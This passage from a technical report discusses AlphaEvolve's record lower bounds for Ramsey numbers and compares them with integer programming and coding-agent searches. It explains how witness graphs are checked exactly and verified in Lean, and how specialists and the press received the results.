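Nagda and colleagues observed that a successful program did not seem to work on other Ramsey numbers. Comparing these three programs helps explain why, since much of what made each one effective is specific to a particular pair (r,s), or even to a particular number of vertices.

The orbit search depends on the arithmetic properties of the number of vertices. The table shows how many orbits the multipliers can produce at the three record sizes.

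| Vertices | Possible numbers of orbits | Distances without a multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 138 | 7, 9, 47 | 69 |
| 147 | 5, 7, 13, 17, 19, 25, 49 | 73 |
| 158 | 3, 7, 27 | 79 |

The program can relax the symmetry gradually on 147 vertices, but on 138 vertices the next option after 9 orbits, which give only 512 unions, is 47 orbits, which give about 141 trillion. A program that samples unions well on 147 vertices may therefore have very few unions to test on 138 vertices, or far too many.

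The seed graph for R(4,13) is just as specific. It contains triangles and gives every vertex 42 neighbours, so it is a poor start for any R(3,s). It does suit R(4,12), and AlphaEvolve's program for that number also starts from it. But the graph's largest independent sets already have 11 vertices, the most that R(4,12) allows, and the program only matched the existing record. Fixed settings can also restrict a search. The R(4,14) program's limit of 48 neighbours per vertex would have excluded Yu's graph, in which every vertex has 64.

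Ramsey searches can be less specialised than this. Exoo and Tatarevic obtained most of their 28 new bounds with variations on one basic method, though they adjusted it by hand for each problem. For example, they set the starting temperature and cooling rate of their block-circulant searches by trial because the best values varied greatly between problems. AlphaEvolve's programs have such decisions written into their code. The outer loop scored each program on a single pair, so working on other pairs did not improve a program's score.

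Some of the ideas reappeared, although the finished programs did not carry over. The program for R(4,17) also builds distance sets from orbits under multiplication. It compares several multipliers at each size and starts from the distance set that worked at the previous size, rescaled to fit. It then improves the set by simulated annealing, which the R(4,14) program does not use. The search covered sizes from 199 vertices upwards and matched the record of 200 without beating it.

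## How a witness graph is checked

The proof that R(4,15) is at least 159 is a list of which of the 12,403 pairs among 158 vertices have an edge. The search method used to find this list is not part of the proof. A reader still has to trust the program that checks the list for violations, but that program can be much shorter than the search program, and several people can each write their own.

### A check by hand

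The 8-vertex circulant graph with distance set {1, 4} is a witness for R(3,4), as shown earlier by an argument about distances. The check below starts from the adjacency matrix instead, as a program would. The digits in each row correspond to vertices 0 to 7, from left to right.

| Vertex | Neighbours | Row of the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 4, 7 | 01001001 |
| 1 | 0, 2, 5 | 10100100 |
| 2 | 1, 3, 6 | 01010010 |
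| 3 | 2, 4, 7 | 00101001 |
| 4 | 0, 3, 5 | 10010100 |
| 5 | 1, 4, 6 | 01001010 |
| 6 | 2, 5, 7 | 00100101 |
| 7 | 0, 3, 6 | 10010010 |

A triangle is an edge plus a third vertex that has edges to both ends, so an edge is part of a triangle only if the rows for its two ends both have a 1 in the same column. Rows 0 and 1 have no such column, and neither do rows 0 and 4. Rotation carries every other edge onto the edge between 0 and 1 or the edge between 0 and 4, so the graph has no triangle.

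Rotation also means that only independent sets containing vertex 0 need checking. The vertices with no edge to 0 are 2, 3, 5 and 6. Edges join 2 to 3 and 5 to 6. Any three of these four vertices include both ends of one of those edges, so no independent set of size 4 contains 0. The graph has eight vertices and passes both tests, which proves R(3,4) ≥ 9.

### Too many subsets to list

A program that ignored the symmetry could check all 56 sets of three vertices and all 70 sets of four. For AlphaEvolve's graphs, listing every set is still practical when checking for cliques, since even the largest graph, with 236 vertices, has only 126 million sets of four. Checking for independent sets this way is much harder.

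| Bound | Vertices in the witness | Possible independent sets of size s |
|---|---|---|
| R(3,13) ≥ 61 | 60 | 5.2 × 10^12 |
| R(3,18) ≥ 100 | 99 | 2.5 × 10^19 |
| R(4,13) ≥ 139 | 138 | 5.9 × 10^17 |
| R(4,14) ≥ 148 | 147 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
| R(4,15) ≥ 159 | 158 | 3.7 × 10^20 |
| R(4,16) ≥ 174 | 173 | 1.5 × 10^22 |
| R(4,18) ≥ 209 | 208 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| R(4,19) ≥ 219 | 218 | 9.9 × 10^26 |
| R(4,20) ≥ 237 | 236 | 5.2 × 10^28 |

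A program testing a billion sets per second would finish R(3,13) in about an hour and a half, but R(4,13) would take 19 years and R(4,20) about 1.6 trillion years. Brute force had been enough for the earlier work on hardness of approximation, where Nagda and colleagues certified their final gadgets by checking every constraint. One of those gadgets had on the order of 4^19 constraints, or 275 billion. R(4,13) has about two million times as many sets to test.

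### Exact search by branch and bound

An exact search avoids most of this work by ruling out large batches of sets at once. Harborth and Krause applied the same branch-and-bound idea to distance sets, but here the program chooses vertices. Swapping all edges and missing edges turns an independent set into a clique, so one routine can look for both.

The program searches for an independent set of size s by keeping a partial set C and a list P of the vertices that could still be added to C.

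1. If C has s vertices, the program reports a violation and stops.
2. It works out an upper limit on how many vertices of P could join C together. If C plus that number is less than s, it abandons this branch.
3. Otherwise it picks a vertex v from P, adds it to C, and repeats the procedure with only those members of P that have no edge to v.
4. If that finds nothing, it has dealt with every set that extends C and contains v. It takes v out of both C and P and goes back to step 2.

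The crudest limit in step 2 is the number of vertices in P. Dividing P into groups in which every two vertices are joined by an edge gives a better one. An independent set can contain at most one vertex from each group, so it can't have more vertices than there are groups.

In the 8-vertex graph, C = {0} gives P = {2, 3, 5, 6}. The program is searching for a set of size 4, so the limit from counting vertices, 1 + 4 = 5, leaves the branch open. Using the groups {2, 3} and {5, 6} lowers the limit to 1 + 2 = 3, which closes the branch. A program that doesn't use rotation then removes 0 and tries C = {1}, where P is {3, 4, 6, 7}. The groups {3, 4} and {6, 7} close that branch too. Any remaining independent set must avoid both 0 and 1. The other six vertices form the groups {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6, 7}, so such a set has at most three members. These three calculations rule out an independent set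 of size 4 without checking all 70 sets.

The program doesn't have to find the best grouping. A poor grouping raises the limit and slows the search, but it never causes the program to miss an independent set.

The rule is less effective on triangle-free graphs, because each group has at most two vertices. In a witness for R(3,13), once C has four vertices, the branch can close only if P fits into eight groups, which hold at most 16 vertices. In a witness for R(4,13), groups can have three vertices, so the branch may close with as many as 24 vertices in P.

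Most of the computing time goes into finding which vertices remain in P, and bitmasks make this fast. A bitmask is a string of binary digits that records which vertices belong to a set. In the 8-vertex graph, the vertices with no edge to 0 have the bitmask 00110110, and those with no edge to 2 have 10001101. The processor compares the two strings and keeps a 1 only where both have a 1. The result is 00000100, so vertex 5 is the only one that could join both 0 and 2. A typical processor handles 64 digits at a time, so three such operations cover all 138 vertices of the witness for R(4,13).

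With these savings, Cremer's two exhaustive checkers each finished checking a 134-vertex witness for R(6,8) in under a tenth of a second, even though the graph has about two trillion sets of eight vertices.

### Why a heuristic can't certify a graph

Many of AlphaEvolve's search programs use quick estimates or random samples to look for independent sets. These methods can miss an independent set, as can the first filter in the R(3,18) program.

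A heuristic that repeatedly picks a vertex and deletes its neighbours can miss the largest independent set, even in a 6-cycle with vertices numbered 0 to 5 in order. If it picks 0, it deletes 1 and 5. If it then picks 3, it deletes 2 and 4 and stops with an independent set of size 2, although {0, 2, 4} is an independent set of size 3. Because the 6-cycle has no triangle, anyone who took 2 as the maximum would conclude that R(3,3) is at least 7, when it is actually 6.

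The graph meant to prove the bound needs an exact test, but a program can safely use estimates to decide which graph to try next. In AlphaEvolve's outer loop, an approximate count of violations in the larger "prospect" graph would affect only the bonus.

### Testing the published files

Nagda and colleagues put all nine record graphs and the search programs on GitHub. Confirming the bounds requires only the graphs. Rerunning a search program would show how well the method works, but failing to find the graph again wouldn't cast doubt on the bound.

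A checker that reads a graph as an adjacency matrix has to do the following:

1. Confirm that the file has n rows of n entries and that every entry is 0 or 1.
2. Confirm that the matrix is symmetric, so that the entry for i and j equals the entry for j and i.
3. Confirm that the diagonal contains only zeros, since a vertex has no edge to itself.
4. Search exactly for a clique of size r.
5. Search exactly for an independent set of size s.
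6. If both searches find nothing, report R(r,s) ≥ n + 1.

Both searches are necessary because each constraint is easy to satisfy on its own. A graph of any size has no clique of size 2 if it has no edges, and no independent set of size 2 if it has every possible edge.

The symmetry test matters because a single wrong digit can hide a violation. Deleting the edge between 0 and 1 from the 8-vertex graph makes {0, 1, 3, 6} an independent set of size 4. Suppose the file has a 0 in row 0, column 1, but still has a 1 in row 1, column 0. A checker that reads only the entries above the diagonal finds the independent set, but one that reads only the entries below it still finds the edge and accepts the graph.

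A worse case is a residue construction on an unsuitable prime, such as the supposed Paley graph on 47 vertices in the summary for R(3,11). If a program enters a 1 in row i, column j whenever j − i is a nonzero square modulo 47, each pair of vertices gets a 1 in one direction and a 0 in the other. A careless checker that requires 1s in both directions for an edge and 0s in both directions for a missing edge would find neither, so it would accept the matrix as a witness for every Ramsey number.

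Errors on the diagonal of the adjacency matrix can also make the search miss violations. If a vertex's diagonal entry is 1 and the program treats the vertex as its own neighbour, the search never adds it to an independent set and may miss a set that contains it.

A checker can use the shortcut at vertex 0 only if the graph is circulant. This is easy to check from the graph's matrix, where each row should be the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last digit moved to the front. For AlphaEvolve's 147-vertex graph for R(4,14), the checker would confirm this first and then test only the cliques and independent sets that include vertex 0.

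The last step in the list is easy to get wrong because a graph on 138 vertices proves a bound of 139. Radziszowski's survey lists bounds, whereas Algorithm 1 of the AlphaEvolve paper takes the size of the best known graph as input. If someone entered the old bound of 138 for R(4,13), the algorithm would treat a 138-vertex graph as only tying the record. The same mistake is possible with the public repository for *A constructive two-parameter Ramsey increment* (2026), which contains a graph on 1,640 vertices for R(12,12). The survey's lower bound is also 1,640, but a valid witness of that size proves 1,641.

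### The bound of 60 that failed its check

Mistakes occur in published lower bounds. The 1995 version of Radziszowski's survey included a claimed lower bound of 60 for R(3,13). Piwakowski refuted the claim in 1996, though Kolodyazhny properly established the same bound about twenty years later.

R(3,13) is now known to be at least 61, so the statement was true even though the evidence for it was wrong. When a graph fails its check, the Ramsey number may still be as large as claimed, but someone has to find another graph to prove it.

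The survey also records an incorrect construction for R(3,10) ≥ 41. A correct one would prove that R(3,10) = 41, because the upper bound is also 41. A false claim that R(5,5) = 50 appeared on the web. According to Radziszowski, some authors still cite it even though others have refuted it more than once. The current upper bound of 46 on R(5,5) rules it out.

Errors in upper bounds can be harder for a reader to find than errors in lower bounds. In 2009, Radziszowski had to recompute several upper bounds because they relied on what he calls an "overly optimistic personal communication".

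### Kejriwal's verification in Lean

A checker can also have bugs, so in December 2026 Kejriwal used Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to prove that a clique search is sound. Soundness means that whenever the search reports no clique of a given size, the graph has none. The proof applies to every graph, so readers don't have to inspect the search's pruning rules, but it doesn't guarantee that the search is fast.

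Kejriwal used this search on 18 published witness graphs. Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies each step of a proof, checked seven of them, with up to 58 vertices. Kejriwal checked the other eleven, with up to 173 vertices, using compiled evaluation, which runs the search as ordinary machine code. These eleven include graphs found by AlphaEvolve.

The sizes of these graphs limit which of the nine record graphs they can be. The smallest record graph has 60 vertices, so none of the nine was among the seven that the kernel checked. The graphs for R(3,13), R(3,18), R(4,13), R(4,14), R(4,15) and R(4,16) are within the 173-vertex limit, while those for R(4,18), R(4,19) and R(4,20) are too large. The 173-vertex graph is almost certainly AlphaEvolve's witness for R(4,16) ≥ 174, because Radziszowski's tables have no other pair with a lower bound of 174.

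### What each mode asks the reader to trust

When the kernel does the checking, it works through the search itself as part of the proof. A reader has to trust the kernel and Lean's three standard axioms, which much of ordinary mathematics in Lean relies on. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10¹⁴* (2026), a computer proof in number theory, lists them by their Lean names:

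- `propext` treats two statements as equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` allows a proof to pick a member of any collection that isn't empty.
- `Quot.sound` makes related objects equal once a proof has grouped them into classes.

With compiled evaluation, Lean translates the search into machine code, runs it and accepts the answer without having the kernel repeat the calculation. This is much faster, but the reader also has to trust Lean's compiler. The soundness proof wouldn't catch a compiler bug that changed the result of the search, because the proof covers the search as Kejriwal wrote it, not the machine code. The number theory paper bans compiled evaluation for this reason.

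Checking everything with the kernel alone can take a lot of computing resources. *A Lean-Certified Proof of K₈(4,2) = 23* (2026), a paper about covering codes, has a main file that needs 143 GiB of memory to check this way, far more than an ordinary desktop computer has. Its practical option for machines with less memory is compiled evaluation. The gap between 58 and 173 vertices in Kejriwal's work reflects a similar compromise.

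Some assumptions remain in both modes. *Climbing the SkyLadder* (Ganesh, 2026) lists them for a search problem from quantum mechanics, where Lean proved that the checkers were sound. The result depends on Lean, the compiled code, the mathematical specification and the handling of the certificate files. For a Ramsey bound, the specification is the definition of cliques, independent sets and R(r,s) in Lean. If it contained an error, Lean could prove a correct theorem about the wrong thing. The matrix in Lean also has to be the one that AlphaEvolve produced, but a copying error would do less damage here, since any matrix that passes both tests proves the bound for its size.

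A separate checker written in another language is a good safeguard against compiler bugs. *Improved bounds for the smallest 4-chromatic graph of girth six* (2026) combines this safeguard with a Lean proof. The paper presents a graph that needs four colours if no two neighbours may share one. The proof uses compiled evaluation, and independent programs check each evaluation, so a bug in Lean's compiler would produce a false result only if there were also errors elsewhere.

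That paper also describes a way to make a difficult check smaller. A direct search inside Lean wasn't feasible because the search trees had more than 200 million steps. An outside solver that could choose a better order found a tree with 209,002 branching points, and Lean verified that this tree covers every case. The solver doesn't have to be trustworthy, because Lean rejects any tree that misses a case. The same method might work for AlphaEvolve's three largest graphs. A fast solver could find how to close each branch, and Lean would only have to confirm that the branches close.

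## AlphaEvolve compared with other search methods

A verified graph proves a lower bound, but it doesn't show that the search that found it was better than other methods. Another program might have found the same graph, or a larger one, with less computation. Judging what the language model added requires comparing AlphaEvolve's results across many Ramsey numbers with what other methods achieved in the same year.

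### The case for AlphaEvolve

Nagda and colleagues argue for AlphaEvolve mainly on the breadth of its results. They report that nearly all known lower bounds came from computer searches, and that each specially designed search yielded only a few of them. They used the same outer loop, AlphaEvolve, for every pair. The programs it produced reached the best possible lower bound for all nine pairs whose Ramsey number is known, matched the record for many other pairs and beat it for nine. For some of the matched records, only a graph had been available, with no description of the search, so readers now have a working program for them. Some of the programs also appear to be new.

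The contrast with earlier work is slightly overstated, because Exoo and Tatarevic raised 28 bounds with one basic procedure. But they adjusted that procedure by hand, and AlphaEvolve automates those adjustments.

Matching the nine exact values is a weak test, because ordinary search methods can do it too. For R(3,7), the program starts from a graph that joins about half of all pairs of vertices, although no vertex in a witness can have more than six neighbours. Plain simulated annealing still turns this poor start into a witness.

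Some of the larger cases are also easier than their size suggests. Radziszowski credits the records for R(4,10) and R(5,8) to Harborth and Krause's search of circulant graphs. Calkin and colleagues found the record for R(5,7) in 25 minutes in the 1990s. AlphaEvolve's programs for these three numbers also search circulant graphs.

### What the model supplied

Part of the language model's contribution was knowledge of the literature. The programs for R(4,12) and R(4,13) start from the 127-vertex cubic residue graph, whose use for R(4,12) was published in 1998. The programs for R(3,19) and R(3,22) start from specific circulant graphs on 56 and 101 vertices, which the summaries describe as known. The model may have reproduced these graphs from its training data or copied them from an earlier program in the population. Neither is close to the size needed for a record, 105 vertices for R(3,19)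 and 130 for R(3,22), so most of the work remained.

This knowledge is not always reliable. According to its summary, the program for R(3,20) starts from a Paley graph on 43 vertices, but no such graph exists. The Paley graph on 47 vertices in the R(3,11) summary doesn't exist either. The R(3,20) program still matched the record of 111, probably because it then generates and tests many distance sets.

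Most of the rest combines standard search methods. For R(4,7), a genetic algorithm mixes and mutates good distance sets to make new ones, and tabu search then repairs the best graph. The program for R(4,10) tracks which distances occur in successful sets and chooses them more often. For R(5,9), the program tries a graph eight vertices larger after each success, and adds just one vertex if that fails. A specialist would recognise all these methods, but may never have tried these particular combinations.

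### What a fair test would need

A new record could be due to more processor time, to the model's knowledge of good methods, or to the outer loop's selection among the model's programs. To tell these causes apart, researchers would have to give equal processor time to a standard search program, to programs that the model writes without seeing earlier results, and to AlphaEvolve. They would also have to repeat each search several times, because each involves chance.

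AlphaEvolve's computing time has to include the programs that failed. If the outer loop tests 1,000 programs, each for an hour on ten processors, it uses 10,000 processor-hours. Exoo and Tatarevic had 288 cores, which could supply that in about a day and a half. With that much extra time, their own program might find a graph with one more vertex.

The summaries of AlphaEvolve's programs don't include the figures needed to compare it with older search methods given equal computing resources. They list some internal limits, such as 500,000 steps for R(3,7) and 15 restarts for R(4,5), but not the number of programs tested, the total processor time, or how many runs of the outer loop ended below the record. Nagda and colleagues describe how their algorithms differ from earlier ones, but this doesn't show how the earlier algorithms would perform with the same resources.

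The paper describes programs for at least 26 pairs whose exact value is unknown, and nine of them set records, a success rate of about a third. It has no summaries for R(3,12), R(3,14), R(3,15), R(4,8), R(4,11) or R(5,6). If AlphaEvolve tried these and fell short, its success rate is lower. They may well be hard cases, since the records for the first three come from Kolodyazhny, those for R(4,8) and R(4,11) from Exoo and Tatarevic's repair of damaged graphs, and the one for R(5,6) from a search by Exoo in 2023.

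Controlled tests of Ramsey methods are possible. Coniglio and colleagues switched off four components of their solver, one at a time and then all together, and ran every version on the same 72 problems with a single processor thread. Switching off all four made the total time 5.7 times as long. Removing one of the components cut the time by 60% on the easiest problems but more than doubled it on the hardest. A test on a single Ramsey number could therefore give the wrong impression of a method.

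### The four bounds added in April 2026

The revised paper raised four more bounds, by three to six each, whereas the March bounds had all risen by one.

| Ramsey number | Old bound | Origin of the old bound | New bound | Graph sizes searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(4,16) | 170 | Tatarevic | 174 | 155 to 180 vertices |
| R(4,18) | 205 | Inequality applied to R(4,17) | 209 | 195 to 225 vertices |
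| R(4,19) | 213 | Two smaller witnesses combined | 219 | Around 216 vertices |
| R(4,20) | 234 | Exoo | 237 | 180 to 240 vertices |

All four programs search mainly among circulant graphs and improve the distance set step by step. At least the first three use simulated annealing.

For R(4,16), three quarters of the changes target a particular violation. If the program finds a clique of size 4, it may remove one of the distances between the clique's vertices. If it finds an independent set of size 16, it may add one of the distances between that set's vertices. The search considers only circulant graphs, so the 173-vertex witness must be circulant.

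The program for R(4,18) groups distances into orbits under multiplication, as the R(4,14) program does. It scans a range of sizes quickly, then searches the most promising ones for longer. It then drops the symmetry and adds vertices, called "ghost vertices" in the summary, one at a time. The program stores all triangles and independent sets of size 17 as bitmasks, so it can quickly test a new vertex's neighbours for violations. It also keeps several of the largest valid graphs as starting points, in case one can't be extended. It is unclear from the summary whether the final 208-vertex graph is circulant or an extension of a smaller one.

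The R(4,19) program moves back and forth between graph sizes and rescales its best distance set to fit each one. For example, a distance of 100 on 216 vertices becomes 101 on 218. The program looks for large independent sets only once a graph has no clique of size 4. A step called "Quantum Teleportation" replaces two distances with their sum and difference, so 30 and 50 would become 80 and 20.

For R(4,20), the score is 1,000 times the number of cliques of size 4, plus the size of the largest independent set, so a single such clique outweighs any possible improvement in the independent sets. If a graph has no such cliques, its score is just the size of its largest independent set. A graph whose largest independent sets have 20 vertices therefore scores 20, whether it has a few hundred of them or a million.

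The same program uses the graph's eigenvalues to choose some of its changes. For a circulant graph, these can be calculated directly as sums of cosines. The term "spectral" is mathematically accurate here, unlike in the R(4,15) summary. If a graph has n vertices, each with d neighbours, and its smallest eigenvalue is −m, an independent set can contain at most nm/(d + m) vertices. For the 5-cycle, d is 2 and m is about 1.618, which gives a limit of about 2.24, so no independent set has three vertices. Eigenvalues can therefore indicate which changes might shrink the largest independent set.

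The programs for R(4,16) and R(4,19) also use a less convincing idea. When the search stalls, they multiply every distance by a number that shares no factor with the number of vertices. This only renumbers the vertices, so a search stuck at the original graph is equally stuck at the new one. On 13 vertices, doubling turns the distance set {1, 5} into {2, 3}, and adding distance 2 to the first set has the same effect as adding distance 4 to the second. The multiplication can help only indirectly, for example when the program uses the new distances on a different number of vertices, where they define a different graph.

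### Better searches or weaker records

The larger gains are partly due to weaker old records, since those for R(4,18) and R(4,19) came from general constructions. Part of the gain for R(4,19) also follows from the new bound for R(4,18). The inequality that gave the old record for R(4,18) implies R(4,s+1) ≥ R(4,s) + 5, so R(4,18) ≥ 209 gives R(4,19) ≥ 214, which beats the old record of 213. AlphaEvolve's search for R(4,19) raised the bound by another five, to 219.

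R(4,16) is better evidence for the method because Exoo and Tatarevic had searched for it directly in 2015, and Tatarevic, working alone, later improved their result. But the best published coverage of circulant graphs stops at 102 vertices, and the new witness has 173. A thorough circulant search by an older method might also have found a graph of this size.

For R(4,20), there was still plenty of room after AlphaEvolve's gain of three. Another search added 15 more within months.

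### A 251-vertex graph for R(4,20)

In August 2026, Yu proved R(4,20) ≥ 252 with a circulant graph on 251 vertices. The original target was R(4,21), whose lower bound of 242 had stood since 1999. That bound looked weak compared with the bound of 314 for R(4,22), which came from a residue graph built on fourth powers modulo 313.

Yu looked for something similar on 251 vertices. The number 251 is the next prime after 241, the size of the old witness for R(4,21), and 250 is divisible by 5, so fifth powers modulo 251 form a proper subset of the nonzero numbers. The construction has three steps:

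1. Combine two of the five classes of 25 distances that multiplication by fifth powers produces into a pool of 50. The class D₀ holds the fifth powers themselves, and repeated multiplication by 6 gives D₁ to D₄.
2. Add distances from the pool at random, as long as the neighbours of vertex 0 contain no triangle.
3. Improve the resulting set by simulated annealing, using only distances from the same pool. The search covered sets of 31 to 38 distances.

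Restricting the search to a pool of 50 distances, rather than all 125, reduces the number of ways to choose 32 of them from about 6 × 10^29 to 1.8 × 10^13. Five of the ten pairs of classes yielded sets of at least 31 distances without a clique of size 4. The pools from these five pairs are equivalent, because repeated multiplication by 6 turns each into all the others, so only one needed to be searched.

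The successful set contains all 25 distances in D₂ and seven from D₀: 1, 2, 4, 10, 25, 50 and 100. The graph with distance set D₂ is a renumbered copy of the fifth-power residue graph, so the new witness is a residue graph with seven distances added. Earlier record graphs were also modified residue graphs.

Because the graph has rotational symmetry, the check only needs to cover sets that contain vertex 0. Vertex 0 has 64 neighbours, and none of their 41,664 triples is a triangle, so the graph has no clique of size 4. A branch-and-bound search then covers the 186 vertices with no edge to 0. It explored about 27 million branches in 1.5 seconds on a six-core desktop processor and found no independent set of size 19, so the whole graph has no independent set of size 20.

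The same graph raises the bound for R(4,21) to 252. The inequality that adds 5 when s rises by one gives a better bound of 257, which Yu does not mention.

AlphaEvolve's program for R(4,20), as summarised, could not have found this graph because it searched up to 240 vertices and then tried to extend valid graphs by at most four more. That range was reasonable when the record graph had 233 vertices, but it ended too early. Calkin and colleagues had suspected that older circulant searches also stopped too early.

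This is the only direct comparison on one of the nine numbers, and the simpler search found a much better bound. It doesn't show how the two methods compare given equal computing time, because Yu reports how long the check took but not the search. Yu also already had AlphaEvolve's bound as a target to beat, and used a language model, Grok 4.6, to help with the literature search, checking computations and writing. The key choice was the pool of distances, which came from an analogy with an older residue graph.

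### Integer programming for R(3,s)

Coniglio and colleagues used integer programming to search for circulant graphs. Integer programming is a method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a list of linear conditions. Each possible distance d has a variable y_d, which is 1 if the distance set contains d and 0 if not.

For R(3,4) on eight vertices, the program has four variables. Distances 1 and 2 together would create a triangle because 1 + 1 = 2, so the program includes the condition y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, along with similar conditions for the other possible triangles. If the solver first returns the distance set {1}, which gives an 8-cycle, a check finds the independent set {0, 2, 4, 6}, whose vertices are all at distance 2 or 4 from one another. The solver then adds the condition y₂ + y₄ ≥ 1 and runs again. If it keeps distance 1, it can't use 2, so it must use 4. The set {1, 4} satisfies every condition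 and gives the familiar witness.

A new condition excludes every distance set that leaves the same independent set intact, including sets that the solver hasn't tried. If no distance sets remain, the solver has proved that no circulant witness of that size exists. A failed search by AlphaEvolve's annealing programs doesn't prove this.

The method raised the lower bound for R(3,s) for every s from 24 to 49 except 27, where it matched the record. Coniglio and colleagues report gains of 2 to 11 over the best bounds from other methods. The largest gain is for R(3,46), whose bound rose from 360 to 371. The April 2026 survey already listed values from an earlier version of their work for ten of the numbers, and the gains over the survey's bounds range from 2 to 10.

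The search for these results lasted several months, and each run had up to 24 hours on eight processor cores. The researchers repeated some runs and varied the solver's settings, so the time of any single successful run isn't very informative. They used ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex for basic coding tasks and editing, but no language model designed the search.

The integer programming search of circulant graphs produced more new bounds than the AlphaEvolve paper, and most of its gains were larger, but the two sets of results concern different Ramsey numbers. AlphaEvolve's programs for R(3,s) stop at s = 22, and circulant graphs cannot achieve its two new bounds in that family, for R(3,13) and R(3,18). Integer programming was effective where the distance sets were too long for earlier circulant searches to finish, but it could not have replaced the searches that broke the circulant symmetry.

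Kejriwal also tried to improve published lower bounds with a series of methods that needed little computation, including sweeps of Cayley graphs and graphs built from random points in space, but none succeeded. Kejriwal reported the scale and limits of these attempts so that others would not repeat them unknowingly.

### A coding agent and a single prompt

The closest alternative to AlphaEvolve is a language model that writes search programs without evolving a population of them. In October 2026, Cremer used OpenAI's coding agent Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol to raise the lower bound for R(6,8) from 134 to 135 and for R(8,10) from 343 to 345. Cremer set the objectives and suggested strategies, and the agent wrote and ran the code. One idea came from the winning entry in a contest about packing Christmas trees. The agent first used an ordinary workstation and later up to 76 processor cores.

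For R(8,10), the search began with a 342-vertex circulant graph that Kuznetsov published in 2016. Adding an exact copy of vertex 0 created 10,146 violations. Four rounds of local search reduced these to 102, 30, 6 and 0 in about half an hour. The agent had this 343-vertex witness less than two hours after Cremer first asked it to improve a bound. It then added another vertex and repaired that graph, but this took much longer.

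R(6,8) was harder. Radziszowski mentions its old bound as one that looks weak but isn't easy to improve. The agent copied a vertex of Exoo and Tatarevic's 133-vertex graph and joined the copy to the original, which created 281 cliques of size 6. Repair reduced the violations to seven, then stalled. Flipping any edge in a violation would have raised the total by at least 17. The agent therefore left those seven in place and searched for changes to other edges until the smallest such increase was only 8. Further preparation and repair removed the remaining violations.

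The agent's basic repair program resembles AlphaEvolve's program for R(4,13). Both store every current violation, update the list after each flip, use tabu search and make random flips when progress stops. Both also extend a graph by copying a vertex. An evolving population therefore doesn't seem necessary to produce this kind of program, although the AlphaEvolve paper had been public for about seven months and the agent used a newer model.

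Cremer also reports three other 343-vertex witnesses for R(8,10), which GPT-6 Pro found in separate ChatGPT sessions. The only instruction in each session was "Improve the Ramsey lower bound for R(8, 10)". The three graphs differ from one another and from the agent's, however their vertices are numbered.

Nagda and colleagues had left open whether prompting a language model directly could find such objects. It did for R(8,10), where the sessions beat the old record by one, the same as AlphaEvolve's margin on each of its March numbers. Cremer doesn't describe how the model searched or how many other sessions failed, so the success rate is unknown. The result also doesn't establish that prompting would work for R(3,13) or R(4,13), whose records may be harder to beat. Even in a session with no instructions about method, the model may do a great deal of computing before it answers.

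The table compares the four sets of new bounds.

| Work | What a language model did | Bounds raised | Computing reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagda and colleagues | Wrote the search programs in an evolutionary loop | 9 | No totals in the program summaries |
| Yu | Helped with literature, checking and writing | 2 | 1.5 seconds for the main check |
| Coniglio and colleagues | Helped with basic coding and editing | 25 | Up to 24 hours on eight cores per run, over several months |
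| Cremer | Wrote and ran the search code under direction | 2 | Up to 76 cores at a time, with times for many stages |

The counts don't show which method is better, because some Ramsey numbers had much weaker records than others. Cremer states that the successful runs are not a controlled comparison of search methods, and the same caution applies to comparing rows of the table.

### Where the nine bounds stand

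As of early December 2026, Yu's bound for R(4,20) appears to be the only published improvement on any of AlphaEvolve's nine bounds. All five bounds from March and the April bounds for R(4,16), R(4,18) and R(4,19) are still the records.

For the six surviving R(4,s) bounds, unlike the two R(3,s) bounds, a larger circulant witness may still exist.

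## How the results were received

### Specialists

The new bounds drew little reaction from specialists. In the April 2026 revision of his survey, Radziszowski covers the five March bounds in half a sentence, after a 2023 result by Exoo for R(5,6). The note names Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta but doesn't mention AlphaEvolve or language models. In it, Radziszowski does express some surprise at Kolodyazhny's earlier results, which raised bounds by one.

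The bounds' placement in the survey is more informative than the note. Four of the five March bounds, all except R(3,18), belong to the main table. The four April bounds belong to the tables for larger numbers, where Radziszowski expects some records to be easier to improve. By his standard, most of the March gains were harder to get, although they were smaller.

This revision of the survey does not include the April bounds. It still lists 234 for R(4,20), although Yu cites it for the newer bound of 237. Anyone who relies on the survey alone could announce R(4,20) ≥ 235 as a record, even though that bound was surpassed in April.

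Later papers accept the nine bounds and differ mainly in tone. Cremer mentions them neutrally, as a recent addition to a long history of computer constructions. Coniglio and colleagues are cooler, writing that AlphaEvolve "further illustrates the computational difficulty" of raising such bounds, since it matched many records but improved "only" nine. Their own integer programming method improved 25, all in the tables that Radziszowski expects to be weaker.

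A low success rate could reflect the difficulty of the problem or the limits of AlphaEvolve. Kejriwal's failed attempts to improve published bounds are some evidence that the problem is hard, although Kejriwal deliberately used few resources.

### Public reactions

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, praised the work in March. The news digest *AI advancing pure-math bounds (Ramsey numbers)*, from AI Research & Policy Brief, quotes him as calling Ramsey numbers "notoriously hard" and the five improvements "amazing to see". His company built AlphaEvolve, so his praise is not an independent assessment.

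The digest also wrongly says that AlphaEvolve improved the bounds "notably for the case of R(5)", apparently a misreading of Hassabis's "5 classical Ramsey numbers". Mathematicians often write R(k) for R(k,k), as Computational Complexity's *The New Result on Off-diagonal Ramsey Numbers* (2026) explains, so R(5) would mean R(5,5). Nagda and colleagues report no result for R(5,5).

The mistake makes the achievement sound much larger, because R(5,5) is one of the most famous unknown numbers in combinatorics. Coniglio and colleagues repeat a remark by the mathematician Paul Erdős about aliens who threaten to destroy the Earth unless humans find R(5,5) within a year. Erdős thought the best minds and fastest computers could probably do it. He said that if the aliens asked for R(6,6) instead, humans would have to attack first.

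The digest calls the result a "landmark achievement" on numbers that remain unknown "despite decades of dedicated effort". Those decades refer to the search for exact values, and AlphaEvolve found no new exact value. In March it beat five records by one vertex each, and only the record for R(3,18) had lasted two decades.

In a 7 May overview of AlphaEvolve's uses, Google DeepMind (2026) lists the Ramsey bounds among records broken on "classic mathematical challenges", without saying how large the gains were. It also quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who says that such tools let mathematicians quickly test possible inequalities for counterexamples. His comment is about optimisation problems in general, not the Ramsey results.

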